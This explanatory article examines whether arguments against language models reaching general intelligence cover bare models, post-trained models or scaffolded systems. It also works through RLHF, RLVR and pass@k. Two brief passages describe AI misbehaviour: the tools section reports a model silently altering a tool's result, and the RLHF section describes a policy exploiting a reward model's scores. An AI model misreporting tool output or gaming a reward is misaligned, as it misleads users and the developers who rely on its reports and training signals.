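# Language-model skepticism and scaffolding: whether the case against general intelligence covers the models alone or the systems built on them

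## What a language model is and what gets added to it

Language-model skepticism is the view that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, cannot reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). By "language model", a skeptic may mean a network that has only learned to predict text, the same network after further training, or a product that adds tools, checkers and memory to the network.

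Skeptics' wording often leaves this open. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as ruling out human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". It also reports that Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, thinks LLMs alone cannot generate truly new ideas. Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with symbolic procedures of the kind he thinks they lack. His claim is therefore compatible with the success of his own product, and perhaps of any other product that contains more than a language model.

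### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. The larger models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. Software produces a passage by drawing one token according to these probabilities, appending it to the input and running the model again, until it draws a stop token or reaches a length limit. Meijer's *Virtual Machinations* treats all text generation as repeated calls to a single function.

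Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. For a text of T tokens, developers minimise the loss

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, and P_θ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, writes the same objective without the minus sign, as a sum to maximise.)

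Given the text "Paris is in France", a network predicts each word after the first from the words before it. It might give "is" a probability of 0.5, "in" 0.25 and "France" 0.8. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (0.69, 1.39 and 0.22), which is 0.77. If a small change to the weights raises the probability of "in" to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.54, so training moves the weights in that direction. The loss does not measure whether the text is true. If the document had said "Paris is in Texas", training would have raised the probability of "Texas" in the same way.

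Pretraining repeats such corrections over an enormous corpus, which for the largest K2-Horizon model was 15.1 trillion tokens. A *bare model* is a model after this stage, run by sampling text with no further training and no outside software. Although the loss is simple, predicting text as well as current models do has required complex internal representations of language, as Transformer notes. But the loss does not measure whether the output is what a user wants. A bare model that receives a question may answer it or continue with more questions, since webpages contain both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely.

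### Self-supervised or semi-supervised?

Pretraining needs no human labels, because the text contains the right answer to every prediction. Researchers usually call it self-supervised for that reason, as *Beyond Static Models* (2026) and *MALBO* (2025) do.

The word "semi-supervised" goes back to the 2018 paper that introduced the first GPT, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, in which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used it for a two-stage method. First they trained a network to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books, which they called unsupervised training. Then they added an output layer and trained the network on labelled examples of a particular task, such as judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The "semi" refers to the mixture of unlabelled and labelled data. Somewhat confusingly, they also classed unsupervised pretraining as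 a special case of semi-supervised learning, reasoning that its purpose is to find a good starting point for the labelled task.

So the 2018 term fits pretraining plus supervised fine-tuning, but it is a poor name for a modern chatbot's pretraining. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

### What developers add

Some additions change the model's weights through further training. *Post-training* means all training after pretraining. Other additions are part of a *scaffold*, or *harness*, which is software outside the model that determines what text the model receives, which tools it can call and what happens to its output.

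| Addition | What goes in | What comes out | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | Prompts with written answers | A model that answers in the manner of the examples | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People's rankings of the model's outputs | A model tuned towards answers that people prefer | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards | Tasks, and a program that scores attempts | A model tuned towards attempts that pass | Yes |
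| Chain of thought | A prompt | Written reasoning, then an answer | Not while the model runs |
| Tools | A request in the model's output | A result, inserted into the model's input | No |
| External checker | A proposed answer | A pass, a failure or an error message | No |
| Memory | Notes, documents, earlier conversation | Text added to the model's input | No |
| Multi-agent scaffold | One task, divided among several model runs | Reports that one run combines | No |

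**Fine-tuning on examples** trains the model on different text but keeps the next-token loss, which developers apply only to the tokens of the answer, given the prompt. To build InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of the behaviour they wanted. Fine-tuning has since grown in scale, and the largest K2-Horizon model was fine-tuned on 330 billion tokens.

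**RLHF** suits qualities such as tone or politeness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that these have no single correct response to imitate, but people can still rank several responses. In the InstructGPT project, contractors ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, researchers trained a separate *reward model* to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This comparison measured how useful the outputs were to the raters. On some public language benchmarks, RLHF made the model worse until the researchers mixed some of the pretraining objective back in.

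**RL with checkable rewards** replaces the reward model with a program, such as a unit test or an answer key. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose it over RLHF because every training prompt had an unambiguous correctness check, whereas a learned reward model's errors could have swamped the training signal. The checks can cover long sequences of actions as well as short answers. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the K2 Team trained five specialist versions, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with knowing when to abstain. Each acted in an environment such as a sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five sets of weights and fine-tuned the result on examples, so the order of the training stages is not fixed. Whether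 such training creates abilities or only brings out existing ones is in dispute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", takes the view that it only brings out existing ones.

**Chain of thought** is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each reasoning token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that writes more reasoning also does more computation before answering. A prompt can elicit this reasoning without further training, but in current models reinforcement learning has usually shaped it, which is why the table's "not while the model runs" is qualified.

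**Tools** depend on an interruption. In Meijer's example a user asks for the weather in Palo Alto. The model writes a call to a weather tool and, left to itself, would go on to invent the result, say rain and 40°F. The surrounding software stops generation at that point, runs the real tool, inserts "Sunny and 80°F" and lets the model continue. The model can still spoil the result. Meijer describes a case in which the tool returns 10,000°F and the model silently reports 100°F. (A correction of that kind would be welcome from a colleague, but it makes the tool an unreliable remedy for the model's own errors.)

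**An external checker** tests whether a proposed answer is correct, and it may be the same program that supplied rewards during training. A unit test used as a reward changes the model's weights, but when the scaffold runs that test after deployment, the test can only reject an answer or send back an error message for another attempt.

**Memory** mostly means choosing what text to include in the model's input, which has a maximum length. Meijer compares the input to a computer's working memory, because software finds relevant passages in a larger store and loads them when a question calls for them. The model can then answer from documents that weren't in its training data, but the network is unchanged once the software removes the passages.

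**A multi-agent scaffold** runs a model several times with different assignments. Meijer finds the name "a bit pretentious", since such a system amounts to a tool with another language model behind it. It can still make a difference. @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* (2026), a Japanese trade report, describes a test by the AI company Cohere on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild 200 programs from their documentation and observable behaviour. The score is the average share of hidden tests that the rebuilt programs pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1% alone and 61.8% as a leader with workers, all running the same model. More specific instructions to plan, implement and verify raised the lone agent's score to 57.7%, closing over half of the original gap, and the team's to 63.1%. Together, the scaffold and instructions raised the score by 11 points without changing the model's weights.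 Teams cost four to seven times as much as a single agent.

### Two boundaries

The table shows two possible boundaries for "the language model". The *pretraining boundary* separates learning to predict text from all later training. The *software boundary* separates the trained network from the programs around it.

An objection can lose its force at one boundary and survive the other. Suppose the complaint is that language models merely imitate what people have written. It applies to a bare model and to one fine-tuned on human examples, but RL with checkable rewards favours whatever passes the check, whether or not anyone has written it before. Now suppose the complaint is that a model's weights stay frozen after training, so that it cannot learn on the job. Post-training ends before deployment and does nothing about that. If anything in the table answers the complaint, it is memory, which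 lies beyond the software boundary. (A 2024 exchange between the writer JWS and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt concerned this boundary.)

Neither line is sharp in practice. Developers now insert a stage called *mid-training*, which uses the same next-token loss on selected data. The largest K2-Horizon model was mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens, including records of agents at work, formatted as chats. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), mid-training teaches models habits such as checking their work and backtracking, which reinforcement learning later amplifies. The guide cites a study called OctoThinker, in which one reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed on Llama models, whose mid-training had included less reasoning. A gain that appears during post-training may therefore depend on earlier training data. The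 pretraining corpus is no longer all human writing either, as about 10 trillion of the K2-Horizon tokens are synthetic.

The boundary between the model and the software around it is also blurred. When the K2 Team evaluated its merged model, it found that the model handled unfamiliar harness formats poorly, and it corrected this with a last round of fine-tuning. That round partly adapted the network's weights to software outside the network. Removing the scaffold from such a model leaves a different model from the one that would have existed if no one had planned for a scaffold.

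### Two meanings of general intelligence

The other half of the skeptic's claim, about AGI, is also ambiguous. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends only on performance, not on how a system acquired its skill.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks and allowing for how far the tasks depart from what it already knows. He does not measure skill directly because developers can "buy" it. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, they can reach high performance on any task they know of in advance. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's benchmarks, accordingly describes AGI on its *ARC-AGI Series* page as matching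 the learning efficiency of humans. It calls the economic definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

Driving shows how a system could meet OpenAI's definition of general intelligence but not Chollet's. Transformer's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, which at 30 miles an hour would be 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as many. That ratio overstates the human's advantage, because many of Waymo's miles come from carrying passengers after it could already drive, and a teenager has spent years seeing and moving about before the first lesson. If a company took Waymo's approach to one occupation after another and combined the results in a single system, that system would satisfy OpenAI's definition once it outperformed people at most paid work. It would still fail Chollet's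 if it needed millions of practice runs for each new job. A machine that learned as quickly as a bright school-leaver, but had not yet learned any trade, would meet Chollet's definition and fail OpenAI's.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance definitions can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while definitions based on skill acquisition can narrow to aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The choice of standard also affects how much an addition counts. Ten thousand more hours of reinforcement learning on accountancy bring a system closer to OpenAI's standard if they make it better at accountancy. By Chollet's standard, those hours count against the system, and it gets credit only for what it can then learn with little further training.

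### A coding agent in late 2026

Products that people call "an AI model" usually combine most of the components in the table. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, set up a team to build harnesses in 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026) describes the team's prototype, which monitors developers' group chats and suggests fixes without being asked. DeepSeek set out to rival Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic writes in its glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

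The model inside such a system is already more than a text predictor. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, is one example. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup that relies on the vendors' own pages, notes that users cannot switch off its reasoning. Even someone who calls this model directly, with no harness, gets a text predictor that has been post-trained and that produces a chain of thought.

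Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what happens when a user asks for failing tests to be fixed. The model requests a test run, and the harness runs the tests and returns the errors. The model then searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits the code and runs the tests again, repeating this cycle until the work is done or the user steps in. The test suite serves as an external checker. Memory consists of instruction files that the user writes and notes that the model saves for itself. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes at the start of each session. When the conversation becomes too long for the model's input, the harness replaces it with a summary, which can lose detailed instructions from early on. The model can also give parts of a job to subagents, which work on separate inputs and send back summaries. In the terminal's current default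 mode, a separate classifier model reviews most of the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as risky.

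## Which systems the skeptics' claim covers

A coding agent such as Claude Code combines a post-trained model with a harness, a test suite and a store of notes. Whether a skeptic's claim applies to it depends on how much the claim covers. There are four versions, from weakest to strongest:

- *The bare-model claim*: a model that has only learned to predict text will not reach AGI at any feasible scale.
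- *The post-training claim*: neither will a language model that developers have trained further with examples, human feedback or reinforcement learning.
- *The scaffold claim*: neither will such a model inside a straightforward general-purpose scaffold, meaning one that runs unchanged across many kinds of task.
- *The whole-system claim*: neither will any system with a language model at its centre, whatever else its builders add.

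Each claim entails the weaker ones, if adding nothing to a model counts as a special case of adding something. So the whole-system claim entails the other three, and the scaffold claim entails the post-training and bare-model claims. Disproving a weaker claim therefore disproves every stronger one. If a bare model reached AGI, all four claims would be false. If a post-trained model reached it only with the help of a general-purpose scaffold, the scaffold and whole-system claims would be false, but the post-training claim would still be true.

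The same holds for degrees of belief. Someone can be 90% confident of the bare-model claim and 30% confident of the whole-system claim. But if new evidence cuts their confidence in the bare-model claim to 20%, their confidence in the whole-system claim has to fall to 20% or lower.

The scaffold claim includes the word "general-purpose" because a programmer can always write the solution to a particular task into the scaffold. A language model that passes chess positions to a chess engine plays superb chess, but the engine's programmers solved that problem. The phrase "at its centre" is vaguer. If a language model only translated a user's requests for a planning program that did everything else, most people wouldn't call the result a language-model system, but no sharp line separates that case from Claude Code.

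All four claims are about what AGI will consist of, not who or what will invent it. A skeptic can accept all of them and still expect clumsy language-model systems to help researchers find the algorithm that replaces those systems.

### Impossible, or only too expensive?

The words "at any feasible scale" matter because many objections to language models are really about cost. The online essay *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* illustrates this with an imaginary industry built on insertion sort, which builds a sorted list by inserting items one at a time. Insertion sort works on a list of any length, so a skeptic who says it will never sort a million items is wrong. But its running time grows with N², where N is the number of items, while a better algorithm's grows with N log N. For a billion items, that is roughly 10¹⁸ steps compared with 3 × 10¹⁰, so a skeptic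 who predicts that the industry will run out of money has a much stronger case.

Language models may be in a similar position. If they memorise patterns where a better algorithm would learn from the situation at hand, they need more capacity for each new kind of task. They could still handle any single task, but general intelligence might require more capacity than is practical.

The essay lists scaffolding among the possible answers, and its readers disagreed about it. One thought scaffolding would not change the underlying problem. He pointed to Tesla's Autopilot, which by his estimate has about 10,000 times as much training data as a person and still isn't at human level. Another argued that people rarely invent concepts either. He thought people are better than language models at testing their clumsy guesses against data, and that a scaffold might easily supply that step. The first reader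 was defending something like the scaffold claim, which the second rejected, but neither had a measurement that would settle the matter.

### How the reason limits the claim

The argument behind a skeptic's claim often determines which systems the claim can cover. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts skeptics' arguments into five kinds by the limit each invokes.

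Three of the five would apply to any computer program. They hold that human-level language generation is uncomputable, that it is computable but would take an infeasible amount of time, or that it isn't a computational process at all. The physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems belongs in this group. He concludes that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do what human minds do. His conclusion, if correct, also applies to systems without a language model, so it is broader than the whole-system claim.

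The other two kinds of objection concern the network. One holds that language models lack *representational capacity*, so that no setting of the weights would be enough. Guerzhoy includes the "stochastic parrots" argument of Emily Bender and colleagues in this kind, because they liken language models to n-gram models, which predict a word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model can't add two arbitrary integers but a calculator can, so an objection of this kind may fail once the model has tools.

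The last kind of objection, about *learnability*, is that suitable weights exist but a language model can't find them from a feasible amount of data. Post-training might overcome this limit, since it supplies both different data and a different training method.

Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments are about learnability, including Yann LeCun's 2022 case that language models lack a world model (an internal model of how things in the world behave). This result comes partly from Guerzhoy's method, which by default treats a claim that language models lack some mechanism as a claim about learning. He does this because theorems show that large networks can represent a very wide range of functions. Still, if he is even roughly right, many skeptics' reasons concern how developers train the model and leave open what happens when someone builds software around it.

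### The main skeptics

*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* groups François Chollet, Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell as the "LLM Skeptic", but warns that this may misrepresent them individually. They and the other prominent skeptics differ in which system they criticise and what they would add to it.

| Skeptic | Date | System criticised | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
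| Emily Bender and Alexander Koller | 2020 | "a system trained only on form", meaning text alone | Data connecting words to the world would help; more text would not |
| Gary Marcus | 2022 | "deep learning" | Explicit symbols and rules would help; scale alone would not |
| Yann LeCun | 2022 onwards | Systems made "just by scaling LLMs" | A learned world model would help; more text would not |
| Steven Byrnes | 2023 onwards | LLMs, including scaffolded and multimodal ones | He expects AGI to need a different, more brain-like learning algorithm |
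| Melanie Mitchell | 2024 | GPT models, as tested on altered puzzles | Her tests concern the models without tools |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | 2024 | LLMs "by themselves" | External checkers would help; asking the model to check itself would not |
| François Chollet | 2025 | "the largest of generative models" | Program search would help; he doesn't accept in-context learning as real adaptation |
| Richard Sutton | 2025 | LLMs, which he sees as "mimicking people" | Continual learning from experience would help; he doubts that imitation is a good base for it |

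Bender and Koller argue that language modelling without grounding "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Their claim is about understanding rather than AGI, and it doesn't apply to a model whose training connects words to things. Kambhampati limits his claim to models "by themselves", so it doesn't cover a model with an external checker.

Marcus and Chollet object to neural networks in general. The chapter *Future of AI* in Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes them as backward-looking databases that fit past data and fail in situations the data doesn't cover. His example is an image classifier that has never seen a sofa and labels a leopard-print one as a leopard. But both recommend combining neural networks with symbolic methods, and a language model could be the neural part. So neither is committed to extending the skeptics' claim to whole systems built on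 language models.

Sutton and Byrnes come closer to it, since each wants a different kind of learning at the core. Byrnes has written that he expects LLMs to plateau before transformative AI, "but, well, who knows, I guess. Shrug."

Mitchell's tests show why it matters whether a result is about a model alone or a model with tools. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis gave GPT models letter-string analogies, puzzles in which a solver works out how one string of letters changed and applies the same change to another. When the researchers shuffled the alphabet, the models' scores fell far more than people's did. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that GPT-4 could solve the shuffled versions once it was able to write and run code. Both findings can be true, since the tool compensated for a weakness that Mitchell and Lewis had found in the model alone.

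For some skeptics, though, adding to the model weakens the case for general intelligence. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) argues that generative models carry "anthropogenic debt" because people supply the well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data, and leave the machine only simple computations such as adjusting weights. A hand-written scaffold adds to that debt. By this standard, a better score with a scaffold shows only that people did more of the work. The objection is much weaker if the system can write its own scaffold, or if one scaffold works for thousands of tasks that its author never considered.

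Two of the skeptics have changed which systems their claims cover. In December 2024 Chollet credited OpenAI's o3, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, with an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked. The same year, Kambhampati began to distinguish "large reasoning models" from LLMs. In his usage, a reasoning model's success doesn't refute a claim about LLMs. This usage is defensible, but it limits his original claim to models with little or no training beyond pretraining, and readers who call every chatbot an LLM will think the claim covers much more.

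### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

The broadest objection is mathematical. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that some program behaves as people do. But they claim to prove that no feasible procedure can find such a program by learning from data.

The skeptics imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who draws examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it, and both are strings of zeros and ones. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way in situations of up to n bits.

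The conditions are generous. The data contain no errors or sampling bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The standard of success is also very low. For each situation, some set B_s of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like, and the program passes if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) only has to be *non-negligible*, which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. Suppose 32 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like. Random choice then succeeds 3.125% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Ingenia's program would need to succeed only 3.135% of the time. The method doesn't have to find such a program on every run, only with non-negligible probability. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning.

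To show that it is intractable, they link it to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The examples are pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. They are guaranteed to fit one of two cases, and the problem is to tell which. Either a short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that length beats a coin toss by more than a negligible amount. The two cases can be hard to tell apart because a short program can produce bits that look random to anyone who doesn't know the program, as a good cipher does.

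Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method the pairs (x, y), treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
2. Test the program that it returns on fresh pairs.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

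The method will find a better-than-chance program on some of the runs if a perfect program exists, and on none of them if it doesn't. The procedure would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no quick solution, so Ingenia's method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

If the theorem holds for human behaviour, it covers every form of training, since Ingenia may use any method. Scaffolds aren't clearly exempt, because a network and the software around it together make up one program, and if that program is shorter than K, it is among Ingenia's candidates. Van Rooij and colleagues also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could feasibly model each capacity and feasibly join the parts, they would have a feasible method for the whole, which the theorem excludes. The argument would then establish the whole-system claim and also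 rule out many systems without a language model.

They conclude from this that current AI systems are "decoys", which look human-like in lax tests but fail rigorous ones. They think it astronomically unlikely that anyone will build something like a human mind in the next few decades.

Even a sound proof would not rule out AGI entirely, because the theorem is about *human-like* behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" as nearly equivalent, but a chess engine can beat every living player without choosing the moves a person would. Similarly, a system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI by doing most paid work better than people while behaving quite unlike them.

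### The gap in the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof fails because the meaning of D changes partway through. D is the distribution of human situations and behaviours in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The first step above depends on this change, because it gives the learning method pairs that may have nothing to do with people.

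A method that learns human behaviour well might be useless on such pairs. If y came from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly work backwards, we would not expect any learner to succeed. Human behaviour has much more structure; for example, the rules of chess restrict a player's moves, and the images people see have regularities. Guerzhoy reads the theorem as showing that no feasible method can learn *every* distribution of this kind, which computer scientists have known, roughly, since the 1980s.

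He tests the proof by replacing "AGI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. Every step still holds, yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet in 2012. The proof would even imply that no method can learn the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. Van Rooij and colleagues do allow that learning may work in very simple situations, where n is small, and they might count ImageNet as one. But the brightness rule is easy to learn for images of any size, so that reply doesn't answer his objection.

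The underlying mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is. Deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but quick when each condition involves only two variables. Van Rooij and colleagues would need to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

Guerzhoy sees serious obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would first have to define human behaviour mathematically, and would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more readily than others. Convolutional networks learn from photographs efficiently because their design suits the structure of images, and some other design might suit human behaviour equally well.

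One possible repair assumes that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour must include some unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy doubts the premise, since people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the training data include the written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning will certainly fail, but we learn nothing interesting about AI from that failure.

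Even with its generous conditions, van Rooij and colleagues' result isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of anything engineers are attempting. They say that these conditions make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so building human-like AI must be at least as hard. Perfect data do make the task easier, but requiring the method to work on arbitrary distributions may make it far harder.

This reply seems decisive against the proof, but it doesn't show that human-like behaviour *is* learnable, and Guerzhoy is careful to say so. In the 2026 paper he adds a more speculative argument. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth or P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. (Most computer scientists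 believe that P and NP differ.)

That argument is weaker than his reply to the proof. Evolution had billions of years and did not work by copying samples of human behaviour. A task can also be tractable in the theorist's sense and still cost more than any company could pay, so the dispute is again about whether the cost is feasible.

### What researchers were asked

The best-known figure for expert opinion is that 76% of respondents to a survey thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey accompanied a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), and had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. Just over half were from North America.

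Respondents could choose which topics to cover. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. The 76% is therefore a share of the people who answered the AGI question, who may number fewer than the full 475. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* gives the 76% and the 475 together without that qualification.

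News reports also changed what the question was about. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* presents the result as doubt that "the current technology of large language models" will lead to AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, also leaves out scaling.

In early 2025, "current AI approaches" included robotics, image and video models, reinforcement learning, and hybrids of neural networks with symbolic reasoning, as well as language models. Anyone who thinks scaling up all of these is unlikely to produce AGI should think the same about scaling up language models alone, so that paraphrase is a fair inference even though nobody asked that question.

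The Decoder's headline doesn't follow from the AAAI survey. A researcher might believe that a language model would reach AGI if someone invented a good memory system for it. She would answer "unlikely" to the AAAI question, because scaling existing methods wouldn't produce that invention. But she would reject the whole-system claim, because she expects AGI to have a language model at its centre. The survey would still count her with researchers who regard language models as a dead end.

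The survey's wording also leaves unclear whether "current AI approaches" includes scaffolded systems. It doesn't mention tools, checkers or memory, so a respondent could reasonably count existing agents or leave them out.

The questions on reasoning come a little closer to showing which of the four claims researchers hold. AAAI reports that 61.8% of those who answered thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, and 76.9% rated the integration of learning with reasoning as very important. These answers suggest that many respondents expected some kind of hybrid, but it isn't obvious how to measure "half" of a system. If a language model writes a program and an ordinary computer runs it, one researcher might call the system almost entirely neural and another might call it half symbolic. A survey would have to describe the four systems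 and ask about each separately to show how many researchers hold each claim.

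## Further training: fine-tuning, human feedback and reinforcement learning

If post-training only brings out abilities that a bare model already has, the case against bare models extends almost automatically to post-trained ones, because any limit on the bare model also limits every model developers build from it. But if post-training can create new abilities, a skeptic who has found a limit in text prediction still has to show that the limit remains after post-training.

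Fine-tuning on examples can teach a model something new. It uses the same loss as pretraining, so a model can learn from the examples whatever it could have learned from more text. But the ability then comes from whoever wrote the examples, whether a contractor or a stronger model. Reinforcement learning is the harder case, because the model learns from scores on its own attempts, without being shown better ones.

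### Learning from people's preferences

RLHF starts with comparisons. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a preferred answer.

The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Developers usually assume that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

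P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is predicted to be equally likely to choose either. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a three-point gap gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step, a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the language model, which researchers call the *policy*, to make high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model is reliable only for text that resembles what people compared. A policy that chased the score alone could end up writing strange text that scores well and that nobody likes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model π₀, and maximise the average of

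r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the updated model gives to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Suppose the original model gives the kind of answer raters like best 1% of the time, those answers score two points more than all others, and β is 0.5. Their probability is then multiplied by e⁴, or about 55, and after all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, it has risen from 1% to about 36%. If those answers had started at one in a billion, the same multiplier would have raised them to only about 55 in a billion.

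With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 485 million, enough to raise the probability of even the one-in-a-billion answer to about a third. But in practice the algorithm learns only from answers the model writes during training, and the model would have to write about a billion answers before it produced that one.

### Learning from a program's verdict

RL with checkable rewards, which researchers usually call RLVR (for "verifiable rewards"), has the same difficulty with rare answers. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model attempts a problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

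Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

GRPO makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one attempt in eight is right, its A is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts includes at least one success about a third of the time. When it solves a problem once in a million attempts, a realistic training run will probably never include a success.

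### Counting attempts

Researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to distinguish new abilities from greater reliability. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

A hypothetical test has two problems. The base model, before reinforcement learning, solves each 5% of the time. The tuned model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

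| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 5% | 45% |
| Pass@64 | 96% | 50% |

Anyone who wants one answer should use the tuned model. But from the 14th attempt onwards the base model has the better chance, because the tuned model has lost the second problem altogether. (The base model's advantage is only useful to someone who can tell which of the attempts is right.)

Researchers usually draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate can mislead when c is zero, since a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average will fail 64 times in a row about 53% of the time. And because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, it would produce any answer with enough attempts, so an ability is "new" only relative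 to some number of attempts.

### Base models ahead at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL with checkable rewards. For mathematics they mainly used Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The tests ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. They also tested code generation and mathematics problems that included pictures.

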